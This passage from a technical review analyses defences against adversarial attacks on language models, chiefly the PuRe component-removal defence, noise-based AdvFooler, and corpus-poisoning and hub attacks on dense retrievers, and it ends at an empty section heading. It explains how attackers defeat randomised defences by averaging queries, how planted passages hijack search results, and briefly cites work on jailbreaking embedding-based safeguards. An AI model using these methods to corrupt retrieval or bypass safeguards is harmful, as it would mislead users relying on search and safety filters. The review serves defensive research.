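Abouzaid and colleagues did not test a model that was identical except for the removal step, so we can't tell from these results how much that step contributed. The two models probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how much fine-tuning each received, because clean accuracy also rose by 10 to 35 points. In the original experiments, removal usually lowered it when a model was trained and tested on the same dataset. The results are therefore not clear evidence against the idea that PuRe fails on large decoders.

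Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. On HotpotQA, the undefended model was more accurate under attack than when it was not attacked. Abouzaid and colleagues define attack success as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, so this share and the model's accuracy under attack should add up to 100% if it answers every input. On FEVER, they add up to 109% for the model with removal. The study is therefore weak evidence that PuRe works on larger models.

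## Which part of the defence does the work

PuRe uses random numbers to find a direction in each text's token vectors, removes that direction, and passes what is left through an attention step. Only the removal is directly connected with isotropy. When Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately, the attention step alone protected BERT-base better than removal alone. Some of the gain may also come from the randomness, which an attacker can average out over repeated runs.

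### Removal and attention, apart and together

The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under TextFooler, and the average accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS (calculated from the published figures).

| Version of BERT-base | SST2: clean | TextFooler | Average | MRPC: clean | TextFooler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09 | 6.32 | 16.8 | 84.40 | 2.32 | 3.3 |
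| Removal only | 91.71 | 10.27 | 20.7 | 84.12 | 7.83 | 9.9 |
| Attention only | 91.98 | 16.09 | 26.0 | 83.48 | 12.35 | 13.4 |
| Attention and exact removal | 91.76 | 24.49 | 33.1 | 75.77 | 3.86 | 5.1 |
| Attention and randomised removal (PuRe) | 90.88 | 30.37 | 37.9 | 82.20 | 17.22 | 17.4 |

A more even space is probably not the main source of robustness, because removal alone brought less than half of the full defence's gain on both SST2 and MRPC. On SST2, average accuracy under attack rose by 3.9 points with removal alone, 9.2 with attention alone and 21.0 with the full defence. On MRPC, the gains were 6.6, 10.0 and 14.0 points.

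Wang and colleagues write that each part significantly surpasses the baselines on its own. This is true if the baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, but not if it includes the rival defences. On SST2, the accuracies for removal alone imply an APDR of 77.4% (lower is better), and five of the nine rivals did better. Attention alone has an implied APDR of 71.7%, which only ALS beat. On MRPC, attention alone would be level with FreeLB in second place, behind DNE. Attention alone, a mixing step with no learned weights, would therefore have been one of the stronger defences in the comparison.

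On SST2, the two parts together gain 21.0 points, more than the 13.1 points from adding their separate gains. One possible reason is that removing the dominant components makes the token vectors nearly cancel when averaged, and the attention step disturbs this cancellation, so more of the signal survives. But the same should happen on MRPC, where the combined gain of 14.0 points is smaller than the 16.7 points from adding the separate gains. Measuring the length of the pooled vector in each version would test this explanation.

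The result also depends heavily on how strongly PuRe applies the attention step:

| Scaling factor | Clean accuracy, SST2 | Under TextFooler | APDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.43 | 17.46 | 70.6 |
| 1.0 | 91.32 | 23.28 | 65.1 |
| 1.5 (PuRe's setting) | 90.88 | 30.37 | 58.4 |
| 2.0 | 90.50 | 20.48 | 68.3 |
| 2.5 | 90.39 | 18.67 | 68.0 |

At a factor of 0.5, PuRe would have done slightly worse on SST2 than ALS, the best rival, which had an APDR of 69.8%. The results at 1.5 are identical to PuRe's main results on the SST2 test set, so Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the factor by looking at test results. That choice probably inflates PuRe's results on SST2, and to a lesser extent on the other datasets.

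The peak at 1.5 is suspiciously sharp. Raising the factor to 2.0 lowers accuracy under TextFooler by almost 10 points. Either the method really is this sensitive, or accuracy under attack varies by several points between training runs. If it varies that much, chance could account for much of the 3.9-point gain from removal alone on SST2. Repeating each ablation with several random seeds would show which explanation is right.

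### Exact and randomised decomposition

The best evidence for removal comes from the exact decomposition, which uses no random numbers. Adding exact removal to the attention step raised average accuracy under attack on SST2 from 26.0% to 33.1%, and switching to the randomised version raised it to 37.9%. If we add the parts in this order, attention accounts for 9.2 points of the gain, removal for 7.1 and randomisation for 4.8. The shares would differ in another order, but removal appears to help on SST2.

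PuRe's randomised version uses eight random vectors, and using more brings it closer to the exact version. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% with eight vectors to 27.84% with 16 and 25.70% with 32, compared with 24.49% for the exact version. The pattern was similar under PWWS but less regular under TextBugger, where accuracy was highest with 16 vectors. We would expect accuracy to fall this way if errors in the approximation were protecting the model.

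The randomised method should find a clearly dominant component almost perfectly, so it is puzzling that these errors would be large enough to matter. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the output varies when PuRe processes the same text repeatedly. Anyone with the trained model could measure this by running each test sentence through it a few times.

Randomness could help in two ways. It could act as a regulariser, changing the weights during training, and the resulting robustness could be real. It could also make the decomposition unpredictable, so that an attacker finds it harder to work out which changes are effective. That protection might disappear once the attacker repeats each query. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each model used the same kind of decomposition in training and testing. Running the trained PuRe model with an exact decomposition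 would distinguish between them and require almost no extra computation.

Exact removal appears to do harm on MRPC. The version with attention and exact removal averaged 5.1% under attack, against 13.4% for attention alone. Its clean accuracy was also 6.4 points below that of the randomised version, or about 111 of the 1,725 test pairs. Confusing an attacker can't explain the gap in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack. More likely, something went wrong in training the exact version, perhaps in the gradient of the decomposition, or this row of results contains an error.

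A second table in the same paper makes an error more plausible. This table compares running times, but it also lists how far each method lowers the APDR on MRPC, and it gives 13.66 points for exact removal. The accuracies in the ablation imply an APDR of 93.2%, which is only 2.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The two tables agree on 17.17 points for randomised removal, so randomisation accounts for 14.3 of those points if the ablation is right, or 3.5 if the running-time table is right. In the latter case, exact removal achieves about 80% of the full gain on MRPC, close to the 76% it achieves on SST2. The running-time table therefore fits the SST2 results better than the ablation does, but only a rerun could show which is correct.

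The ablation also appears to swap two clean accuracies on SST2. It lists 90.88% for exact removal and 91.76% for randomised removal, but the main results give 90.88% for the randomised version. The table above uses the corrected order. Wang and colleagues conclude that randomisation improves robustness with no apparent loss of accuracy, but with the corrected order, it lowers clean accuracy on SST2 by 0.9 points.

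### How random outputs mislead an attacker

Noise in the model's confidence scores can spoil an attacker's ranking of the words in a text. Suppose that deleting "clever" from a review lowers the confidence by 10 percentage points and deleting "script" lowers it by 8. If each score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the attacker will rank the two words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. The attacker makes similar mistakes when comparing synonyms, and so wastes swaps and queries on changes that have little effect.

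Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built a defence called AdvFooler on this effect alone. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the hidden representations each time the model processes a text, and requires no training. Let $I$ be the importance of a word, meaning the fall in the correct label's score when the attacker deletes or masks it. If the noise has variance $\nu$ in every coordinate of a layer, then to a first approximation

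$$I_{\text{noisy}} \approx I + a \cdot \varepsilon_1 - b \cdot \varepsilon_2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(I_{\text{noisy}}) \approx \nu\left(\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the noise vectors in the two queries, and $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the score with respect to the layer for the original and altered texts. (The published theorem leaves out the squares.) More noise makes the ranking less reliable, but the average of $I_{\text{noisy}}$ is still $I$.

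Hoang and colleagues set AdvFooler's noise so that clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, and attacked 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. On AGNEWS, which contains news articles in four categories, AdvFooler raised BERT-base's accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8% to 50.1%. On IMDB, which contains long film reviews, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 49.1%. The noise also helped models that already had another defence; for example, it raised the accuracy of a model trained with FreeLB from 49.9% to 63.2% under TextFooler on AGNEWS.

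AdvFooler was much less effective in the PuRe experiments. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the APDR by 4 to 11 points on the six main datasets, while PuRe lowered it by 17 to 32. Different test conditions may explain some of the gap between the two papers. Hoang and colleagues limited how many queries an attack could make and what share of the words it could change. Their texts were also mostly longer, which gives a misled attacker more wrong words to choose from.

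On SST2, adding noise to an ordinary model raised average accuracy under attack by 5.9 points, close to the 4.8 points that PuRe gained from randomisation. Randomness could plausibly explain those 4.8 points, but it's unlikely to explain PuRe's full gain of 21.0. PuRe's randomness also enters only after the final layer, which counts against it as the main cause, because noise in AdvFooler protected the model better in an early layer than in a late one.

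The AdvFooler experiments also suggest that the PuRe comparison may have run SAFER without its vote over altered copies of each text. Hoang and colleagues found that SAFER took 1,772 seconds to process the IMDB test set, while an undefended model took 75.

### What happens when the attacker averages

An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. In the example with "clever" and "script", averaging 25 answers for each word cuts the chance of ranking them wrongly from 24% to about 0.02%, but takes 25 times as many queries.

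Hoang and colleagues tried a version of this against AdvFooler, using attacks that average over the noise:

| Dataset and attack | Undefended | AdvFooler, standard attack | Averaging, same query limit | Averaging, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS, TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 40.5 |
| AGNEWS, TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 38.6 |
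| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

With the same limit on queries, averaging made the attacks weaker, because they ran out of queries before finding a successful change. With ten times as many, it eliminated about two-thirds of AdvFooler's benefit on AGNEWS, but only 11% to 21% on IMDB. (For the last row, the table of averaging results gives a starting value of 40.7%, which belongs to a different attack. With that value, averaging would seem to have had no effect.)

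Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging is of limited practical use against AdvFooler. That is reasonable if the defender can enforce a query limit, but it is less informative about the model itself, since a limit would slow an attack on any model. The IMDB results may also understate what averaging can do, because ten times the original limit might still be too few queries for long texts.

In a separate test, Hoang and colleagues used HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients, to alter texts against the noise-free model, and then gave those texts to the noisy one. Accuracy on AGNEWS was 48.3%, compared with 60.8% when HotFlip attacked the noisy model directly and 37.7% for the undefended model. More than half of the apparent protection therefore came from misleading the attack, while the rest remained even when the attacker ignored the noise.

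PuRe has had no equivalent test. Its random numbers could also lower its measured robustness slightly, because an attack program may count a chance error as a success even if the model would give the correct label on a second run. In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues dealt with this by running each attacked text five times and taking the most common label.

### The similarity measurements

Wang and colleagues support the isotropy explanation with similarity scores and anisotropy estimates for final-layer token vectors. But the anisotropy estimate in the PuRe model was already almost zero before the module acted. If isotropy protects the model, the protection comes from how training changed the weights, and a training penalty might achieve the same effect without removing components at inference.

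The numbers also fit poorly with the premise that the removed direction holds content common to all texts. In the ordinary model, tokens from the same sentence point in similar directions (0.794), but the low anisotropy estimate suggests that tokens in general do not (0.129). The dominant direction in one text therefore can't be the same as in most other texts. It may be specific to each text, in which case it probably carries some of the text's content.

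Average cosine also can't detect a dominant component that all texts share and that encodes the label. If the tokens of every positive review pointed along some direction $u$ and those of every negative review along $-u$, half of all random pairs would have a cosine of 1 and half would have a cosine of −1. The average would be 0 even though all the vectors would lie on one line. Such a component might well arise in a classifier that has learned to push two classes apart. PuRe's small loss of clean accuracy doesn't rule it out, because the model can learn to store the label elsewhere when it trains with the module in place.

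One could find out which of these is true by comparing the dominant directions of different texts, ignoring their signs, and testing how well a text's position along its removed direction predicts its label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the top component might hold useful information in some tasks, such as a key legal concept when classifying legal texts, and suggest checking what it contains before removing it.

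The tokens leaving the module are highly similar to each other, but this is weak evidence that they carry richer meaning, because the attention step probably just makes them more alike.

Wang and colleagues also use a method called UMAP to plot token vectors in two dimensions. In the ordinary model, very common words such as "the" cluster near the dominant directions, while in the PuRe model they are more scattered. Wang and colleagues argue that such clusters give attackers predictable directions to exploit. But UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can distort distances and directions. The plot also doesn't show where attacked texts move.

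The PuRe paper also proposes that the defence brings an attacked sentence closer to the original. Closeness alone wouldn't be enough, because shrinking all vectors also brings texts with different labels closer together. The useful measure would be how far an attack moves a text relative to the distance between the classes. The paper doesn't report this, or anisotropy estimates for the versions with only removal or only attention. The attention-only model resists attacks better than the removal-only model, so if it turned out to be less isotropic, isotropy would be unlikely to be the main cause of robustness.

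### Attackers who know the defence

A failed attack doesn't show that a defence would stop other attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from one major conference, all of which came with evidence of robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by making the model's gradients useless to standard attacks. Athalye and colleagues adapted attacks to each of these seven and defeated six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each original paper had placed on the attacker.

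The two defences that didn't rely on making gradients useless to an attacker both trained the model on attacked images. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adaptive tests can also provide evidence that a defence works.

According to Athalye and colleagues, gradients can become useless when they are missing or numerically unstable, when they are random, or when they shrink or grow too much over a long computation. PuRe's gradients might be unstable when a text's top two components are almost equally strong, and they may also be random. TextFooler and PWWS don't use gradients, but they estimate much the same information by changing words and measuring the scores, so noisy scores can distort their estimates in a similar way.

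Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on randomness to support using a randomised decomposition. That work includes a 2017 defence by Xie and colleagues that randomises images before classifying them. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0%, so success against standard attacks is weak evidence for the value of randomness. This doesn't show that PuRe would fail, particularly as it keeps most of its SST2 gain with an exact decomposition.

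Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a false defence. For example, an attack that can't see inside the model may do better than one that can, or an attack may fail even when it can change the input without limit. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences pass the whole checklist and still owe their apparent robustness to obscured gradients. They add that obscured gradients are often the main source of robustness in defences that inject noise.

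Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attack. They accept that an attacker who knows about PuRe could look for changes that avoid the removed components, and they call testing against such attackers "a critical next step". They expect such an attack to be much harder, partly because the decomposition is random. However, averaging might remove that obstacle, and an attacker who can turn the removed direction by changing a few words need not avoid it entirely.

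### Missing controls

Several cheap comparisons would show more clearly why PuRe works:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Remove each text's second component instead of its first | Whether the dominant component matters, or whether removing any strong component helps |
| Remove a random direction | Whether deleting a direction helps regardless of which one it is |
| Remove one direction computed from the whole corpus | Whether the direction has to come from each text |
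| Subtract each text's average token vector | Whether PuRe mainly works by removing the mean |
| Combine the attention step with noise, without removal | Whether removal adds anything beyond attention and randomness |
| Keep the trained weights but use an exact decomposition | Whether randomness helps during training or only confuses the attacker |

A direction drawn at random from all 768 dimensions holds on average only 0.13% of a text's squared length, whereas the component PuRe removes holds an estimated 35% or more, based on the similarity scores. Removing the random direction would therefore change almost nothing and make PuRe look good by comparison. Drawing the direction from the space that a 20-token text occupies gives a better test, but the deletion is still much smaller than PuRe's, at about 5% on average. Removing the second component is the fairest comparison, because it is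 usually the strongest direction left and takes almost the same computation to find.

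## Evidence from search models: correlation and intervention

A classifier applies trained weights to a text's representation to predict its label, and those weights can learn to ignore a direction that all texts share. A dense retriever has no such weights. It ranks documents by the cosine similarity or dot product between their vectors and the query's, so the geometry of the space directly determines what a user sees. If crowded vectors make a model easier to attack, the effect should be easiest to find in search. Retrievers with a higher average cosine similarity tend to be easier to disrupt, but when Li and colleagues trained a retriever to spread its vectors out, it did not become consistently more stable.

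### Hubs and planted documents

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs arise in spaces with many dimensions because documents near the centre of a collection are fairly close to every query. *HypRAG* (2026) measured this with 100,000 web passages and 6,980 queries. When the model represented each text by the vector of a special first token, 97% of the passages never appeared in any query's top ten. At least 30% would be absent in any case, because 6,980 top tens have only 69,800 places, but here about 3% of the passages filled all of those places.

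An attacker can also create hubs. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds a few documents to the collection a system searches, so that they turn up for queries they don't answer. Unlike an attack on the training data, this leaves the model unchanged. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues measured how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for questions the attacker had not seen. With Contriever, a retriever that many later studies also tested, a single passage among 2.6 million succeeded for 84% of questions. With the four other models in the main comparison, a single passage succeeded for at most 1%, but 500 passages succeeded for at least half of the questions with every model.

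The planted passages rarely worked on models other than the one they were made for, and had no effect on an older system that matches keywords. The weakness therefore seems to lie in each model's own vector space. These attacks, like most of those below, assume the attacker has full access to the model's weights.

### How crowding could help an attacker

A simplified model shows what crowding should and should not do. Suppose that all vectors have length one, that every query and every genuine document extends the same distance $a$ along one shared direction, and that the remaining parts of the vectors average out to zero. The average cosine between random pairs is then $a^2$. If the remaining parts of a query and a genuine document have a cosine of $\rho$, the overall cosine between them is $a^2 + (1 - a^2)\rho$. A planted document that lies exactly along the shared direction has a cosine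 of $a$ with every query. It outranks the genuine document when

$$a > a^2 + (1 - a^2)\rho, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \rho < \frac{a}{1 + a}$$

| Average cosine ($a^2$) | Planted document outranks genuine ones with $\rho$ below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.81 | 0.47 |

Crowding helps the attacker only up to a point, because the threshold never exceeds 0.5. If a query has ten genuine documents with $\rho$ above 0.5, a hub on the shared direction can't reach the query's top ten, however crowded the space is.

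The model predicts that crowding has no effect when queries are misspelt. A misspelling changes the query's vector, but the genuine documents all extend equally far along the shared direction, so their order depends only on $\rho$. Two retrievers with the same remaining parts would rank genuine documents in the same order as each other, both before and after the misspelling, even if one had an average cosine of 0.8 and the other of 0. Crowding could therefore plausibly make a retriever vulnerable to planted documents, but it is harder to see how it would make one vulnerable to typing errors.

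Measurements in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) fit the first half of this account. They come from ImageBind, a model that places text, images and sound in one space. Its text vectors had an average cosine of 0.219 with each other, so the best possible hub should have an average cosine of about 0.47 (the square root of 0.219) with the queries. The centre of the queries had a measured average of 0.454. Planted images reached 0.392, while the correct images averaged 0.311. On average, a single planted image was the top result for about 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

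In image-to-image search with the same model, image queries were even more alike than text queries (average cosine 0.292), yet a planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an image query is already much closer to other images than a text query is, so a hub must be closer still to rank first. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the number of items also differed. Still, the average cosine among queries doesn't by itself determine how often a hub ranks first, because the closeness of the genuine results also matters.

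### Nine retrievers compared

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the most direct comparison of anisotropy and corpus poisoning in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024, later revised for a 2025 security conference). They built a stronger attack than earlier ones and tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. In the main test, the attacker targeted one topic at a time, such as Harry Potter, and planted ten passages. For six of the nine models, at least one planted passage reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on the topic, averaged over eight topics.

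Ben-Tov and Sharif investigated why the models varied so widely in vulnerability. Among the five that rank by cosine similarity, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. E5 is also far more anisotropic. In their tests, the average cosine between a search query and an unrelated statement was 0.685 in E5 and 0.016 in MiniLM. In the simplified model, these values would let a hub outrank genuine documents with $\rho$ below 0.45 in E5 and 0.11 in MiniLM.

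They then plotted attack success with one planted passage against the average cosine similarity of random text pairs, and found that more anisotropic models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this to queries being spread over a wider region in less anisotropic models, so that more planted passages are needed to cover them. They call the link between anisotropy and vulnerability a hypothesis and leave causation to future work, although in the summary that opens their analysis they state without qualification that isotropic spaces are more robust.

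A plot of only nine models can't separate the effect of anisotropy from the effects of their other differences. The models differ in their underlying architecture, in how they combine token vectors, and in their training. E5 and MiniLM are separate models with different histories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of anisotropy.

Other results from the same study show limits to the protection isotropy could give. When the attacker targeted a single known query, the planted passage ranked first every time in all nine models, including MiniLM, and such an attacker does not need a hub. When the attacker targeted search queries of every kind, a single planted passage never reached the top ten in most models, and 100 passages reached it for only 5% to 20% of queries. This fits the ceiling in the simplified model, since a collection of 8.8 million passages usually contains ten that match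 a query better than a general-purpose hub does. Crowding should therefore matter most in the intermediate case, when an attacker targets many related queries.

The ranking of models can also depend on the attack. Against single queries, Zhong and colleagues' attack reached the top ten for 100% of queries with MiniLM but only 35% with E5, which made E5, the more anisotropic model, look safer. The difference disappeared with Ben-Tov and Sharif's own attack, and they trace the older attack's failures mainly to a technical fault in how it produced its text.

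### Vector length as a separate weakness

The other four retrievers in the study rank documents by dot product, which depends on vector length as well as direction. Suppose a query and a genuine document both have vectors of length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between them, so the document scores 0.9. A planted document with a cosine of only 0.4 scores 1.2 if its vector has length 3. Lengthening that vector raises its score for every query with which it has a positive cosine, no matter how evenly the vectors' directions are spread.

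Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this happened in practice. Against dot-product models, planted passages had much longer vectors than genuine ones, and the attack worked best on the models where the vectors grew longest. On Contriever, the extreme case, one planted passage reached the top ten for every query on a topic. Another dot-product model, a version of MPNet, was much harder to exploit this way, and they could not explain why.

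Zhong and colleagues' main experiments used only dot-product models, in which longer vectors can score higher, so Contriever's near-total failure is poor evidence about anisotropy. Removing a shared direction would not fix this weakness, because an attacker could still lengthen a planted vector in any remaining direction. Ranking by cosine similarity avoids the weakness, and rejecting documents with abnormally long vectors makes it harder to exploit. Ben-Tov and Sharif got past such a filter with a modified attack, but its success on one Contriever model then fell to about 10%.

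### Correlations across seven newer retrievers

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to retrievers built on large decoder models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They planted 50 documents in each of three collections: MS MARCO, NQ (questions people typed into Google) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several articles). The table gives the percentage of unseen queries with a planted document in the top 20 results.

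| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

They also altered the queries in five ways: misspelling a word, swapping two words, substituting a synonym, paraphrasing, and deleting common words such as "the". For each change they measured the percentage fall in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

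For every retriever and collection, they estimated average cosine similarity from 100,000 random pairs of document vectors and IsoScore from 100,000 vectors. They then correlated each measure with each kind of damage. They left out Contriever because of the effect of vector length, so each correlation rests on seven models. Average cosine similarity was most consistently related to damage from misspellings and synonyms:

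| Damage from | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

On MS MARCO, it also correlated with damage from swapped words (0.92) and with successful poisoning (0.91). Of the three collections, only HotpotQA showed a correlation with damage from paraphrasing (0.79).

IsoScore did not correlate significantly with poisoning on any of the three datasets. The correlations were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, so models with more evenly spread variance were, if anything, easier to poison. The evidence linking isotropy to robustness in search therefore concerns the angles between vectors, not how evenly their variance is spread.

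### How much the correlations can bear

With only seven models, the margins of error are wide. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.92, and about 0.27 to 0.98 for 0.85. The links with misspellings and synonyms on NQ are probably real, but they could be much weaker than the measured correlations.

Li and colleagues also computed 36 correlations, one for each combination of two measures, six kinds of damage and three collections. If none of the links were real, about two would still pass the usual 5% significance test. They name seven that passed, all for average cosine similarity, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a strict correction for 36 tests would require a correlation of about 0.94, and only the 0.97 for synonyms on MS MARCO exceeds that. Finding the same link in several collections adds only limited support,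 because the same seven models were used each time and they are not fully independent. For instance, ReasonEmbed is built on a Qwen3 model.

The correlation with poisoning is the most relevant to an attack defence, but it is also the least robust. On MS MARCO, planted documents reached the top 20 for 6% to 10% of queries in three models and for less than 1% in the other four. A high correlation here mainly means that the three vulnerable models had higher average cosines than the others. Two of the three, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, were specially trained for queries that need complex reasoning. Misspellings on MS MARCO also reduced the ranking quality of each by about 27%, compared with 6% to 12% for the three general-purpose decoder models. Specialised training could have separately caused the fragility and the high average cosines, although ReasonIR, which had similar training, resisted poisoning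 well.

The models' ranking by vulnerability also changes between collections. Linq was far harder to poison than DIVER on MS MARCO, but more than three times as easy on HotpotQA. Average cosine similarity probably can't explain a reversal of that size. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that a model's average vector hardly changes across languages and prompts, which suggests that crowding is mostly a fixed property of each model. How easily a model can be poisoned must also depend on the queries and on the genuine documents competing with the planted one.

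The 0% attack success rate against GTE does not show that the model is immune, because Li and colleagues used an improved form of the older attack rather than Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger one.

### Training a retriever to spread its vectors out

Li and colleagues ran an intervention to test whether lowering average cosine similarity would make a retriever more stable. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder model, on MS MARCO with LoRA. In one version, they added a penalty to the training loss that pushed document vectors apart.

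The penalty lowered average cosine similarity as intended, from 0.801 to 0.139 on FiQA, a collection of questions about finance. Retrieval quality did not change, and nDCG@10 was 35.5 with or without the penalty. But when they altered the queries in the same five ways as before, the model trained with the penalty was not consistently more stable. They conclude that average cosine similarity is more useful for diagnosing a fragile model than as a training target.

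Under the simplified model, if most of the original similarity came from a direction that all documents shared about equally, removing that direction would greatly lower the average cosine without changing the document rankings, whether or not the query contains a misspelling. The unchanged quality score fits that explanation.

The result is good evidence against the claim that spreading vectors out is enough to protect against altered queries. As a test of component removal as an attack defence, it has several gaps:

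- The experiment covered altered queries only. Li and colleagues did not test the penalised model against planted documents, which is where crowding has the most plausible causal role. Ben-Tov and Sharif's hypothesis therefore remains open.
- They give no robustness figures for either version, so "no consistent gain" could include a small average gain, or gains for some changes and losses for others.
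- They tested one small model with limited fine-tuning. It was also a fairly weak retriever. Its 35.5 on FiQA is close to Contriever's 33.0 and far below the 64.7 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever.
- A penalty on document vectors only changes the weights during training, whereas PuRe also deletes part of each text's representation. The two operations could have different effects even if they led to the same average cosine.

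### Why a marker need not be a cause

The correlations and the intervention result are compatible if something else causes both anisotropy and fragility. A high average cosine could then help to identify fragile models, but lowering it would not remove the cause of the fragility.

Rare tokens are one possible common cause of crowded vectors and poor handling of misspelt queries. A misspelling often splits a familiar word into unusual fragments, and a model that has learned poor vectors for those fragments will handle the query badly. According to the theory of Gao and colleagues, the vectors of rare tokens also crowd together in the embedding matrix. If rare tokens are the cause, more varied training text could improve both the geometry and the handling of misspellings, while a penalty added at the end would change only the geometry. This is speculative, because nobody has traced the crowding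 of whole-document vectors in these retrievers to rare tokens.

Model size might also explain the correlation. In the Qwen3 family, misspelling a word in NQ queries reduced ranking quality by 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter retriever and 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The success rate of poisoning on HotpotQA was also lower for the larger model, at 11.0% compared with 25.1%. If larger models also have less crowded vectors, comparisons between models of different sizes will show a correlation between crowding and vulnerability even if crowding does no harm. Measuring average cosine similarity at each size would be an easy first check.

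Li and colleagues tried two other explanations without success. GTE reads text in both directions, unlike most decoder models, so they converted Qwen3-0.6B to do the same. The converted model was not consistently more stable, though they note that such a conversion may need far more training than they gave it. They also measured the average spectral norm of each model's weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector, so the average should be higher in fragile models if they are fragile because they amplify small changes. However, it did not correlate significantly with any kind of damage.

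### Whether component removal has been tested in search

As of December 2026, no known study has tested component removal as a defence against corpus poisoning. *ProGRank* (2026) reviews existing defences at the retrieval stage, which filter suspicious documents, rerank the results, split or mask documents, or use a language model to check them. None of these defences changes the geometry of the embedding space.

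The nearest published test concerns text classifiers. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average vector from one model's text vectors and rescaled them, which restored most or all of the accuracy lost to an attack. They report this for words found by their own attack, so it shows little about an attacker who adapts to the subtraction.

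Ren, Sun and Liang measured only how removal affects search quality. They deleted each model's average direction from its text vectors, rescaled the results to length one, and tested 38 models on 182 retrieval tasks. Retrieval clearly improved in 22 models and got worse in four. About four-fifths of the total gain came from five models in one family, and they had deliberately added models that they expected to benefit because of their large average vectors. Deleting a shared direction seldom harmed search, at least in the models they chose, so a security test would be worth running.

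To counter hubs, Zhang and colleagues tried lowering the score of any item that is close to many typical queries. This reduced the share of queries for which a general-purpose hub came first from 85% to 0%. For hubs aimed at a cluster of related queries, the share fell only from 100% to 95%. Deleting one direction computed from a whole collection might likewise block a hub that relies on what all queries share, but not one that relies on what queries about a single topic, such as Harry Potter, share.

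Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, measured how much these two kinds of shared content overlap. In five retrieval models, they compared the average query vector for each topic with the average for all queries. The mean cosine between them ranged from 0.47 to 0.96, depending on the model. Deleting the overall direction would therefore shorten a typical topic vector by only 12% in the model with the lowest cosine and by 72% in the model with the highest. Even after a 72% reduction, queries on the topic would still share the remaining part, and rescaling them would restore their length. An attacker could aim a planted document at that shared part.

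The overlap can also help the defender. Pathak and Sharma screen each new document before it enters the collection by counting how many of several thousand sample queries would return it in their top ten. Because a topic's direction overlaps with the overall one, a document aimed at one topic also moves closer to unrelated queries, which makes it easier to spot. In their main test on one model, the screen caught every effective hub at its chosen setting and rejected about 1% of ordinary documents, but it also rejected 86% of natural hubs. On a version of E5, the most anisotropic of the five models, it caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a topic, so crowding doesn't reliably help the defender either.

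To test removal directly, researchers could take an existing retriever that ranks by cosine similarity, delete one or more shared directions from its query and document vectors, and run a new attack against the modified system. Reusing documents planted against the original model would exaggerate the benefit, because planted documents rarely work on models they weren't made for. The test should include attacks on single topics as well as on all queries, and a control that deletes a different strong direction. Unlike PuRe, this method would need no fine-tuning, so any change in robustness would come from the deletion.

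## Effects on accuracy in encoder models

Without an attack, removing dominant components from the vectors of a pretrained encoder such as BERT makes them much more useful for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Classifiers trained on those vectors improve far less. Removing the components after fine-tuning tends to lower accuracy, because fine-tuning moves information about the task into them.

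### Removing components from a pretrained encoder

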